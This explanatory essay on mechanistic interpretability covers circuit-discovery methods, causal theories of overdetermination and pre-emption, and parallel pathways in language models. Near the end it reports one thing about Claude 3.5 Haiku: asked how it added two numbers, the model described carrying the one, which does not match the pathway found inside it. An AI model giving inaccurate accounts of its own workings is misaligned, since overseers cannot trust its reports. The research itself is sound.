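# Does a single neural-network prediction have one mechanism or several, and how should alternative circuits be reported?

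## Circuits and how they are found in a network

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Its usual unit of explanation is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim accounts for a behaviour or a single prediction. The mechanism is the causal process that produces the output, and a circuit is a claim about where in the network that process occurs. Searching the same network again with different data or a different method often produces a different circuit. The network may contain two mechanisms, both circuits may describe the same mechanism, or the difference may come from the search itself.

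GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and traced it to 26 of the model's components. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits for the same task in the same model. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and each, running alone, ranks the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They share only 96 connections, which is 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. If only one of the circuits had been published, readers would have taken it as the explanation of how the model does the task.

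### The network as a graph

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture that most current language models share. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. Two kinds of component work on these vectors. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: it compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones, and copies over values from wherever the match is good. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind overwrites anything. Each reads the current vector and adds its own output, so the vector is a running sum, which the field calls the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ does this:

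h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′), where h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

The final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks add across all layers. A last step turns that vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary.

Since the sum is shared, each component's output is part of the input of every later component, and one can draw an edge from each writer to each later reader. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for this model. The number is that high because each head counts as three readers, for queries, keys and values. Of these edges, 31,320 end at heads, 1,014 at MLP blocks and 157 at the output. A circuit is a selection of these edges, and a pathway is a connected chain of them from input to output.

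The graph depends partly on the researcher's choices. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions as nodes and did not include the MLP blocks, while the graph with 32,491 edges includes the MLP blocks but does not distinguish between positions. Other graphs use single neurons as nodes. Circuits on different graphs cannot be compared edge by edge.

### Ablation and activation patching

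Researchers find which edges matter for "Mary" by ablating components or edges, which means replacing their signals with ones that lack the information of interest. Looking at the graph is not enough, because nearly all edges carry some signal on any prompt.

Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components depend on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the signal with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what is removed. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated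 names. The third kind, resampling, replaces the signal with the value that the same component takes on another prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a network into states it would never reach on real text. Yet on two tiny transformers whose circuits they already knew, their search method recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with resampled values, so no single replacement is right for every network.

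Activation patching replaces an internal signal in one run of a model with the corresponding signal from another run. Hanna and colleagues illustrate the set-up with the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should predict "are". The first run uses this clean prompt and stores every internal signal. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The third uses the clean prompt again, but takes one head's output from the corrupted run and recomputes everything after that head. If the probability of "are" minus that of "is" drops, the head was carrying information about how many keys there are. A clean signal can also be patched into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first direction as a test of whether the component is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is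 sufficient. Patching can also target a single edge, so that one later component receives the head's corrupted signal while all the others receive the clean one.

The usual measure for the "Mary" task is the logit margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" (most papers call it the "logit difference"). GPT-2 small has an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

### What a good circuit has to do

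Write F(M) for the full model's average logit margin and F(C) for the margin when only the circuit C runs normally and everything else is ablated. Faithfulness is the closeness of the two. Wang and colleagues measured it as |F(M) − F(C)| and got 0.46 for their 26 heads, so that the circuit reaches 87% of the model's margin. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised score that allows comparison across tasks:

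faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's on clean prompts and b′ the full model's on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model does on clean prompts, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted ones. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85. The score also depends on what "only the circuit" covers. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this makes circuits look more faithful than a test that keeps only the selected edges does.

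A circuit is sufficient if it preserves the behaviour on its own, so that F(C) is close to F(M). It is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, so that F(M∖C), the margin of everything outside the circuit, is far below F(M). Both properties depend on the kind of ablation. Some authors call a circuit "faithful" only if it has both. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is seldom sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

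Chen and colleagues tested their pair in both ways, with zero ablation. Each circuit alone scores 100%, and the network without it picks the right name about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in the network. The second circuit can do the task alone, but here it is missing 96 edges, and thousands of other edges feed signals into the same sum. So a circuit can be "necessary" in this sense even when another circuit can do the task.

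Wang and colleagues added two stricter criteria because faithfulness can miss half of a mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, and an explanation that mentions only that one is still wrong about the model. Completeness therefore asks that circuit and model stay alike under further damage: for every subset K of the circuit,

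|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

In the example, let K be the whole circuit the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works through the other circuit, so the gap is large. Minimality is meant to exclude unnecessary components. It requires that for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

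Their own circuit did well on minimality, because every head accounted for at least 1% of the original margin under some choice of K. It did less well on completeness. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst case found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full margin. They also built a deliberately naive circuit with fewer heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's margin, closer than the full circuit, but failed the easier completeness tests that the full circuit had passed, so ranking the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation.

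### How the search methods choose edges

With 32,491 edges nobody can try every subset, and each automatic method is a shortcut.

ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the complete graph and removes edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. At each component, it tests each incoming edge by replacing the signal on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output distribution has moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Each test requires a run of the model. Each decision also depends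 on earlier ones, because ACDC tests edges in a graph from which it has already removed others, and in one case Conmy and colleagues saw the order of the tests change the outcome.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every patch without carrying any of them out. If z is an edge's signal on the clean prompt and z′ its signal on the corrupted one, the score is

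(z′ − z) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the performance measure L changes as the signal changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores for all edges at once, and the k edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. The estimate treats the network as if it were linear, and it is rough. On one small model Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects of patching and found an R² of just 0.27. EAP nevertheless matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall, which says something about how forgiving that comparison is.

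A known failure of EAP is a flat gradient. Where L happens to be level at the clean signal, the score is near zero even if a full patch would change the output a great deal. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, takes the gradient at several blends of the corrupted and the clean input and averages:

(z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L at the blends k/m, for k = 1, …, m

In the experiments, m = 5 was sufficient. The resulting circuits were more faithful than EAP's on many tasks, although both methods' circuits shared most of their components with reference circuits.

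The most recent family of methods learns the circuit by gradient descent. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Edge Pruning (2024) attaches an adjustable on–off mask to every edge and trains the masks, with the network's own weights fixed, to keep the behaviour with as few edges as possible. Edges that are off carry a corrupted or average signal. DiscoGP (2025) also trains masks but sets the signal on switched-off edges to zero, so the circuit has to work without the rest of the network. Its training objective adds penalties for departing from the model's behaviour, for the number of edges, and for any ability of the rest of the network to do the task. Such methods usually find sparser circuits than the others. However, training adds randomness, and Barez and colleagues warn that the result can depend on settings such as the learning rate.

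ACDC and EAP date from 2023, and both are still in use. The software library CircuitKIT (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers thirteen discovery methods, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. The developers have tested six of the methods, including ACDC, across several model families. Two newer methods among the six, IBCircuit and CD-T, need no corrupted prompts. This year, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, and Chen and colleagues built on DiscoGP.

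### Attribution graphs

All these methods return lists of heads and MLP blocks, which are hard to interpret because one block takes part in many unrelated computations. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, have finer nodes. The first step is to train transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the MLP blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders and leaving the attention heads unchanged gives a substitute model.

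An attribution graph records which features are active on one prompt and how strongly each one directly drives the next. According to Barez and colleagues, the weight of an edge is the source feature's activity multiplied by how closely its output, carried through the residual stream and attention heads, aligns with what the target feature reads. If the source writes at several layers, its contributions are added together. The calculation holds attention patterns fixed at their values for this prompt and uses no corrupted prompt. An edge weight in an attribution graph therefore measures the source's direct contribution to the target on one run, whereas an edge score in EAP estimates what would change if the signal were different.

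The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. If a large share of the influence runs through error nodes, the graph leaves that share unexplained. Even a graph with small errors directly describes only the substitute model, and whether the original network works the same way needs a separate test.

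A raw attribution graph is too big to read, so analysts prune it by cumulative influence. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes, and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen fraction of the total. They then do the same with the edges. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) uses pairs of thresholds such as 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. The network does not determine these thresholds, and a different pair leaves a different graph.

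### A circuit for a task and a circuit for one prediction

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. ACDC, EAP and the learned masks were developed to study tasks, and they score each edge by its average effect over hundreds or thousands of similar prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) distinguishes capability circuits, which describe how a model performs a kind of task, from query circuits, which describe how it arrived at one answer. If a model used one pathway for half of the prompts and another for the rest, an averaged circuit could contain both without showing which one produced "Mary" on a particular prompt.

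But averaging helps in practice because it dilutes edges that score high on a single prompt by accident. Wu and Barez applied EAP-IG to the "Mary" task with a budget of 1,000 edges. The circuit for the whole task recovered roughly 65% of GPT-2 small's performance, while circuits for individual sentences recovered less than 50% on average. The gap was wider on harder questions. In a version of Llama 3.2 with 386,713 edges, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges to beat a random selection on multiple-choice astronomy questions.

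The normalised faithfulness score also breaks down on single prompts, because b and b′ can lie close together. In one of their examples the full model scored −0.04 on a marketing question and −0.16 on its corrupted version, and a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10. The formula gives that circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, as if it had recovered the behaviour twice over, when in fact it prefers the correct option and the model does not. Wu and Barez replace the score with

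1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

which punishes a circuit equally for overshooting and for falling short. By that measure the same circuit gets 0.

They also noticed that when a question's own circuit fails to reproduce the model's answer, a circuit from a paraphrase of the question sometimes succeeds. They used this to build a sampling method, which found circuits with 1.3% of the edges that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The earlier need for 100,000 edges therefore came largely from the search method, and is little evidence of how widely the computation spreads through the network.

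## What it means for a prediction to have one mechanism or several

If two searches on the sentence about Mary and John return different circuits, there are at least six possible explanations, and only some involve more than one mechanism.

In a conjunction, the answer needs every part. Suppose one head finds the right name and another carries it to the end of the sentence. If one search returns only the first head and another returns only the second, each has found part of the same mechanism. In a sum, several pathways each add something to the logit margin, and the answer depends on the total. In overdetermination, two pathways are active at once, and either would be enough for the answer. A backup pathway would also be enough, but it contributes little in the normal run and takes over when someone ablates another component.

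Those four situations concern how parts work together on a single prompt. A model may also use different mechanisms on different inputs, in which case two circuits found on different sets of prompts can both be right. Or the two circuits may describe the same mechanism and differ only because the researchers chose different nodes or measured different outputs.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example of this last kind. Earlier researchers had looked for the circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue a numbered list with "4". One feature in their circuit promotes the next item of a sequence, but it had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show where its signal came from. Mueller repeated the search with the same method but measured that feature's activity instead of the model's answer. The resulting graph contained features for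 particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second, and for increasing sequences in the third. This graph has edges that the earlier circuit lacks, but it describes how part of the same process arises.

### A toy example with two pathways

Let a and b be two pathways, each equal to 1 when it is on and 0 when an ablation has switched it off. The answer is correct when the logit margin m is above 0. Four formulas represent the four situations on a single prompt.

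| Situation | Margin m | Both on | Only a off | Only b off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 4ab − 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2a + 2b − 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Overdetermination | 3a + 3b − 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Backup | 3a + 3b(1 − a) − 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish conjunction from sum here, because under both, the answer is right when both pathways are on and wrong otherwise. It also cannot distinguish overdetermination from backup, since in both cases the answer is right as long as at least one pathway is on.

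The margins can. A convenient measure is the interaction between the pathways,

I = m(both on) − m(a off) − m(b off) + m(both off)

which is 0 when their contributions simply add up. For the conjunction I is 4, because neither pathway does anything without the other. For the backup it is −3, because the two together do less than their separate effects would suggest. For both the sum and overdetermination it is 0. These two formulas have the same form, and they differ only in how large the contributions are compared with what the answer requires. A model could move from overdetermination to a sum because a prompt is slightly harder, with no change in how it computes the answer.

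A pathway's measured effect also depends on whether the experiment starts from the normal run or with both pathways off. Switching off one pathway in the normal run lowers the margin by 4 in the conjunction, 2 in the sum, 3 in overdetermination and 0 in the backup case. Switching on one pathway when both are off raises it by 0, 2, 3 and 3 in the same four cases. So a researcher who only ablates single components in the normal run misses both pathways in the backup case, and one who only restores single components to a corrupted run misses both parts of the conjunction.

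*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this for what it calls AND, OR and ADDER gates. Ablating from the clean run can miss edges of OR gates, and restoring signals to the corrupted run can miss edges of AND gates. Each method recovers every edge of the other two gate types. The paper's OR gate keeps its full effect until all of its inputs are gone, so it matches the backup row of the table. In the overdetermination row, margins behave as they would for an ADDER gate, even though either pathway is enough for a correct answer.

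A search for the smallest circuit that still gets the answer right has to keep both pathways for the conjunction and the sum. For overdetermination and backup it keeps only one, because a alone and b alone each give a margin of 2. Which one it keeps is arbitrary and can depend on the order of the tests or a random starting value. A search that also has to preserve the margin does better under overdetermination. With "both off" as the corrupted run, one pathway scores (2 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.5 on the normalised faithfulness measure, below the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, so the search would continue and find the other. In the backup case, one pathway scores a perfect 1, so the score doesn't reveal the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues likewise find that, for their gates, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness has all the edges of the AND and ADDER gates and any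 one edge of each OR gate.

Gradient methods can miss both pathways at once. In the backup formula, the slope of m is 3 − 3b with respect to a and 3 − 3a with respect to b. When both pathways are on, both slopes are zero, so EAP would give each pathway a score of zero and might discard both. EAP-IG would give them the same non-zero score.

We cannot tell from the table's four margins which of the two pathways is the backup, because the backup formula can be rewritten as 3(a + b − ab) − 1, which is symmetric in a and b. We also cannot tell whether there is a backup at all, because the margins would be the same if both pathways were active and fed a component that saturates, so that a second signal adds nothing to the first.

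### The same table for twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured a table of this kind in three small language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from the MLP blocks and patched in their signals from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). With all 12 patched, the models preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096.

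Changing the answer rarely required the whole group of neurons. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer.

The toy example suggests that those models did not have two mechanisms for the right answer. Each subset was enough to change the answer, but that does not show that each was enough to produce it. If losing a and losing b each destroy the answer, the answer needs both, as it does in a conjunction or a sum. The margins fit a sum better than a conjunction. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model), although the subsets' effects were about a fifth smaller than those totals. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold.

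A sum would also explain where the separate subsets turned up. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. When the margin is small, a few neurons are enough to use it up, so a group of 12 can contain two such sets. Yavuz picked the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for one model, and calls the pattern exploratory.

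The toy example also assumes that "off" has only one meaning. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%, but replacing their activity with that from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information specific to Paris. These neurons look like part of the mechanism for "Paris" under zero ablation but not under replacement, so a count of mechanisms also depends on the kind of ablation.

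### Causes that pass unnoticed when they are removed

Ablation experiments rest on an old idea about causation. Hume wrote in 1748 that one thing causes another where, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis turned this into a precise theory. In his theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and a cause is any event linked to the effect by a chain of such dependences.

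In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two kinds of case in which the simple test fails. In the first, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. The forest would still burn if one match were removed, so by the simple test neither match caused the fire. This is called overdetermination. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw is plainly what broke it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and backup in a neural network has the same structure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines pre-emption as a case in which two routes might each have been sufficient, but only one operates and the other is prevented from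 doing so.

Lewis's chains of dependence do not solve the case of Suzy and Billy, because the state of the bottle just after Suzy's rock hits it does not depend on that hit either. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle by then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption led Lewis to revise the theory radically. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) grants that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. The revised theory counts influence on how or when an event happens, as well as whether it happens.

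For a network, that revision is like measuring margins instead of accuracy. In the overdetermination row of the table, removing a leaves the answer right but lowers the margin from 5 to 2, so the revision detects a's effect. It misses a in the backup row, where the margin stays at 2 after a is removed. Similarly, Halpern and Pearl count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering even if it did not hasten, delay or otherwise alter the outcome.

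Their own definition allows the test to take place under changed circumstances. In simplified form, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Both the event and the outcome occurred.
- There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event, and that setting does not interfere with the process that led from the event to the outcome.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

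Both arsonists' matches now count as causes, as expected. If the second match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on the first, and the same reasoning applies with the matches swapped. In the toy example, a and b are likewise both causes under overdetermination.

In the bottle example, if the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy play identical roles and both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, so the shattering depends on his throw only if Suzy does not throw. But in that setting, putting Billy's hit back to its actual value (no hit) leaves the bottle whole. The definition rejects his throw as a cause because the shattering would depend on it only through a hit that did not actually happen. Halpern and Pearl conclude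 that a claim of pre-emption requires a variable whose value differs according to which candidate was the actual cause.

The toy backup also needs such a variable. Let c be the signal that b's pathway delivers, with c = b(1 − a) and m = 3a + 3c − 1. In the normal run c is 0, which identifies b as the backup. If instead both pathways were active and the component that reads them were saturated, a measurement inside the network would detect both signals, but a table of final margins could not distinguish this case from the backup.

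Halpern's later version of the definition, from 2015, is stricter. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that it allows the other variables to be held only at the values they actually had. To test this on a network, one can ablate a while freezing the backup's signal at its normal value. With c held at 0, switching off a lowers the margin from 2 to −1, so a is a cause. Switching off b changes nothing, so b is not a cause.

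The two versions of the definition disagree under overdetermination. With b held at its actual value of 1, switching off a leaves the answer right, so under the stricter version neither a nor b is a cause on its own, and only the pair is. A third approach, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* attributes to Beckers, defines a cause as a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. That makes a and b separate causes again. The theories therefore differ on whether the toy example has two causes or one joint cause, even though all the facts about it are known. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meaning of both terms tends to remain elusive and offers definitions that do not presuppose any one theory of causation.

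Mueller argues that interpretability research took on these problems when it adopted the counterfactual test. Pre-emption is easier to handle, because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and see whether others begin to matter. With simultaneous overdetermination, they may not find a first component to start from. If two neurons both drive a third that is close to its maximum, removing either one alone has little effect, and a search that tests one neuron at a time may reject both. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, also warns that unchanged behaviour after an intervention does not show that a component has no role.

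How often this happens is less clear. Mueller noted in July 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect will often add up in a network, each with a measurable share. Most real cases would then look more like the overdetermination row than the saturated variant, and researchers could find them with margins. But once a search method applies its threshold, the graded effects become a yes-or-no graph, and the earlier problem returns. Mueller recommends both ablating active components and activating inactive ones to check whether the behaviour appears.

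Pathways bring a further difficulty because counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, every edge of a pathway can pass its own test even though the output does not depend on the pathway's starting point. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks. Testing each edge separately therefore gives weaker evidence for a mechanism than testing the whole pathway.

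### Three senses of "contingent"

Halpern and Pearl use the term "contingent dependency" for an effect that depends on a cause only under certain changed circumstances. In the toy backup, the answer depends contingently on b because b matters once a is off. Interpretability researchers can also call an edge contingent in two other senses. An edge may be contingent on the input, so that the model relies on it for some prompts but not others. It may also be contingent on the analyst's settings. When analysts prune one attribution graph at several thresholds, a contingent edge survives in at least half of the resulting graphs but not all.

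An edge can be contingent in one of these senses and not in the others. A backup that delivers almost no signal until there is an intervention will have little weight in an attribution graph of the normal run, so pruning is likely to remove it at every setting. A weak edge that makes the same small contribution to every prompt may appear or disappear as the pruning threshold changes, although its role in the network is not conditional. An edge that the model uses only in sentences with two names could be in every pruned graph for the sentence about Mary and John. So an edge's survival at only some pruning settings is no evidence that it belongs to a backup or to a second mechanism.

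### When two mechanisms count as two

Suppose the two pathways behind "Mary" follow different rules: one detects which name occurs twice and suppresses it, and the other promotes the first name in the sentence. Most people would call these two mechanisms. Now suppose instead that the model contains two identical copies of the first rule in parallel, as in the example Wang and colleagues used to motivate completeness. Whether these are two mechanisms depends on whether one counts rules or copies.

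Components are the easiest thing to count. Two circuits that share few edges occupy different parts of the network, and edge overlap measures how much they share. By this criterion the two copies are two mechanisms, and presumably so are the two nearly disjoint circuits of Chen, Jin and colleagues. The criterion is useful for predicting the effects of damage, since losing one copy leaves the other intact, but it is the least informative about what the model computes. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different structure is not sufficient evidence for different mechanisms, because many sets of edges can carry out the same computation. Overlap is also a matter of degree, and no natural percentage marks where one mechanism becomes two.

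A second criterion is based on the intermediate variables, which are what the network computes on the way to its answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph, much smaller than the model's own, that explains the model's computation. It defines an implementation as a set of circuits that share one interpretation. On this view, the two copies are one mechanism with two realisations, while the two rules are different mechanisms, because one computes "the repeated name" and the other "the first name". The list-continuing circuit in Pythia 70M is a possible real example of different mechanisms, because Mueller reports that it combines a process that promotes the next number with another that copies earlier elements of the list.

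Whether a prediction has one mechanism or several depends on the level of detail in the description. The two rules are the same if both are described as "find the person who receives the drink", but in a fine enough description, even two copies of one rule may differ in how they encode the repeated name. Formal work on small networks has also found that a single circuit can have several interpretations, so examining a circuit may not identify a unique set of intermediate variables.

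The remaining criterion is behaviour on new inputs. If the names are reversed, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the rule that suppresses the repeated name still favours "Mary", but the rule that promotes the first name now favours "John". If the two pathways, each running alone, give different answers here, they were computing different things on the original sentence too. To check that such differences can be detected, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. Under one cue the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six trained models, the researchers confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits they then extracted differed in both structure and function.

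Agreement on new inputs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the researchers may not have thought of an input on which the two would differ. Transfer can also be uninformative, because a component that supplies a constant does the same thing on every input. The capital-city neurons that Yavuz studied supplied a constant. They had almost the same effects on rephrased questions (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00), and setting them to zero lowered the margin on ten new questions by 24%.

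Researchers who compare circuits across different models face a related question, but they cannot rely on shared components to answer it. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so "head 2" in one model has no counterpart in another. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five respects in which two circuits might correspond: their function, when they emerge in training, which layers they occupy, how they connect to other parts, and how their weights are configured. Trott considers function the most important, and borrows the general approach from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical either. Several of these respects could also help compare two circuits in one model. For instance, if the circuits emerged at very different points in training, that would be some reason to consider them separate.

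Of the three criteria, behaviour on new inputs matters most for predicting what a model will do. The intermediate variables matter because they suggest which new inputs to try. A difference in components alone supports only the weaker claim that something sufficient for the answer can happen in more than one place in the network.

### The comparison with biological degeneracy

In 2001, Edelman and Gally described degeneracy in biology as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. For example, several different three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid. In strict redundancy, by contrast, the elements are identical copies. Bayat Makou and colleagues draw on this idea when they suggest that search methods sample from a class of different but interchangeable subgraphs, which they call a form of circuit degeneracy.

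The comparison can be disputed on at least two points. One is what counts as "the same function". Elements that are interchangeable under one condition may behave differently under another, so two circuits that look degenerate on a narrow set of prompts may turn out to be two mechanisms on a broader set.

The other question is whether the degeneracy belongs to the network or to the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues also regard the edges that distinguish their circuits as by-products of the extraction, and compare them to spandrels, the evolutionary biologists' term for features that arise as by-products rather than adaptations. This fits poorly with degeneracy, which is a claim about structures that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. A biologist can tell two DNA sequences apart before asking what either does, but two circuits in a transformer are overlapping selections from one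 graph, and it takes further experiments to show that they are separate routes in the network itself.

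## Parallel pathways and backups behind a single answer

The clearest evidence that a model has two routes to one answer comes from disturbing one route and finding that the other still works. Researchers have reported parallel routes in arithmetic, two-step questions and written reasoning. Sometimes both routes carry signals in the normal run, and sometimes one does so only after an ablation. It is harder to tell whether the answer needs both routes, because many of the experiments do not remove one cleanly.

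### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes to the answer, 95. In the first, which handles approximate size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which handles last digits, features for a 6 and a 9 lead to a feature for sums that end in 5.

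Each pathway narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it alone, so this is a sum in the sense of the toy example. Suppose the size pathway adds 2 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit pathway adds 2 to every number that ends in 5. Then 95 gets 4, and every other number gets 2 or 0. Removing the size pathway leaves 95 tied with every other number ending in 5, while removing the last-digit pathway leaves it tied with the other numbers from 88 to 97.

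These values are invented, but they illustrate a real weakness of the logit margin. If the rival is 92, the size pathway appears to contribute nothing, because it raises the answer and the rival equally. If the rival is 85, the last-digit pathway appears to contribute nothing. A study that uses only one rival could therefore miss one of the two pathways.

In companion experiments, the Anthropic team reversed groups of features by setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left most of the size pathway intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the approximate-size features suppressed the size pathway but not the last-digit pathway. This is good evidence that these are two separate pathways rather than two descriptions of one. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if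 the model had used the 9 in place of the missing 6. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, and the team warns against reading much into such numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998. The pathway therefore performs the same addition on very different inputs, which makes it unlikely to be an artefact of one prompt's graph. When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described carrying the one, so its own account would not have led anyone to this pathway.

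The team found a similar split between two pathways in a smaller, 18-layer model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either starting point greatly lowered the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other pathway's features.

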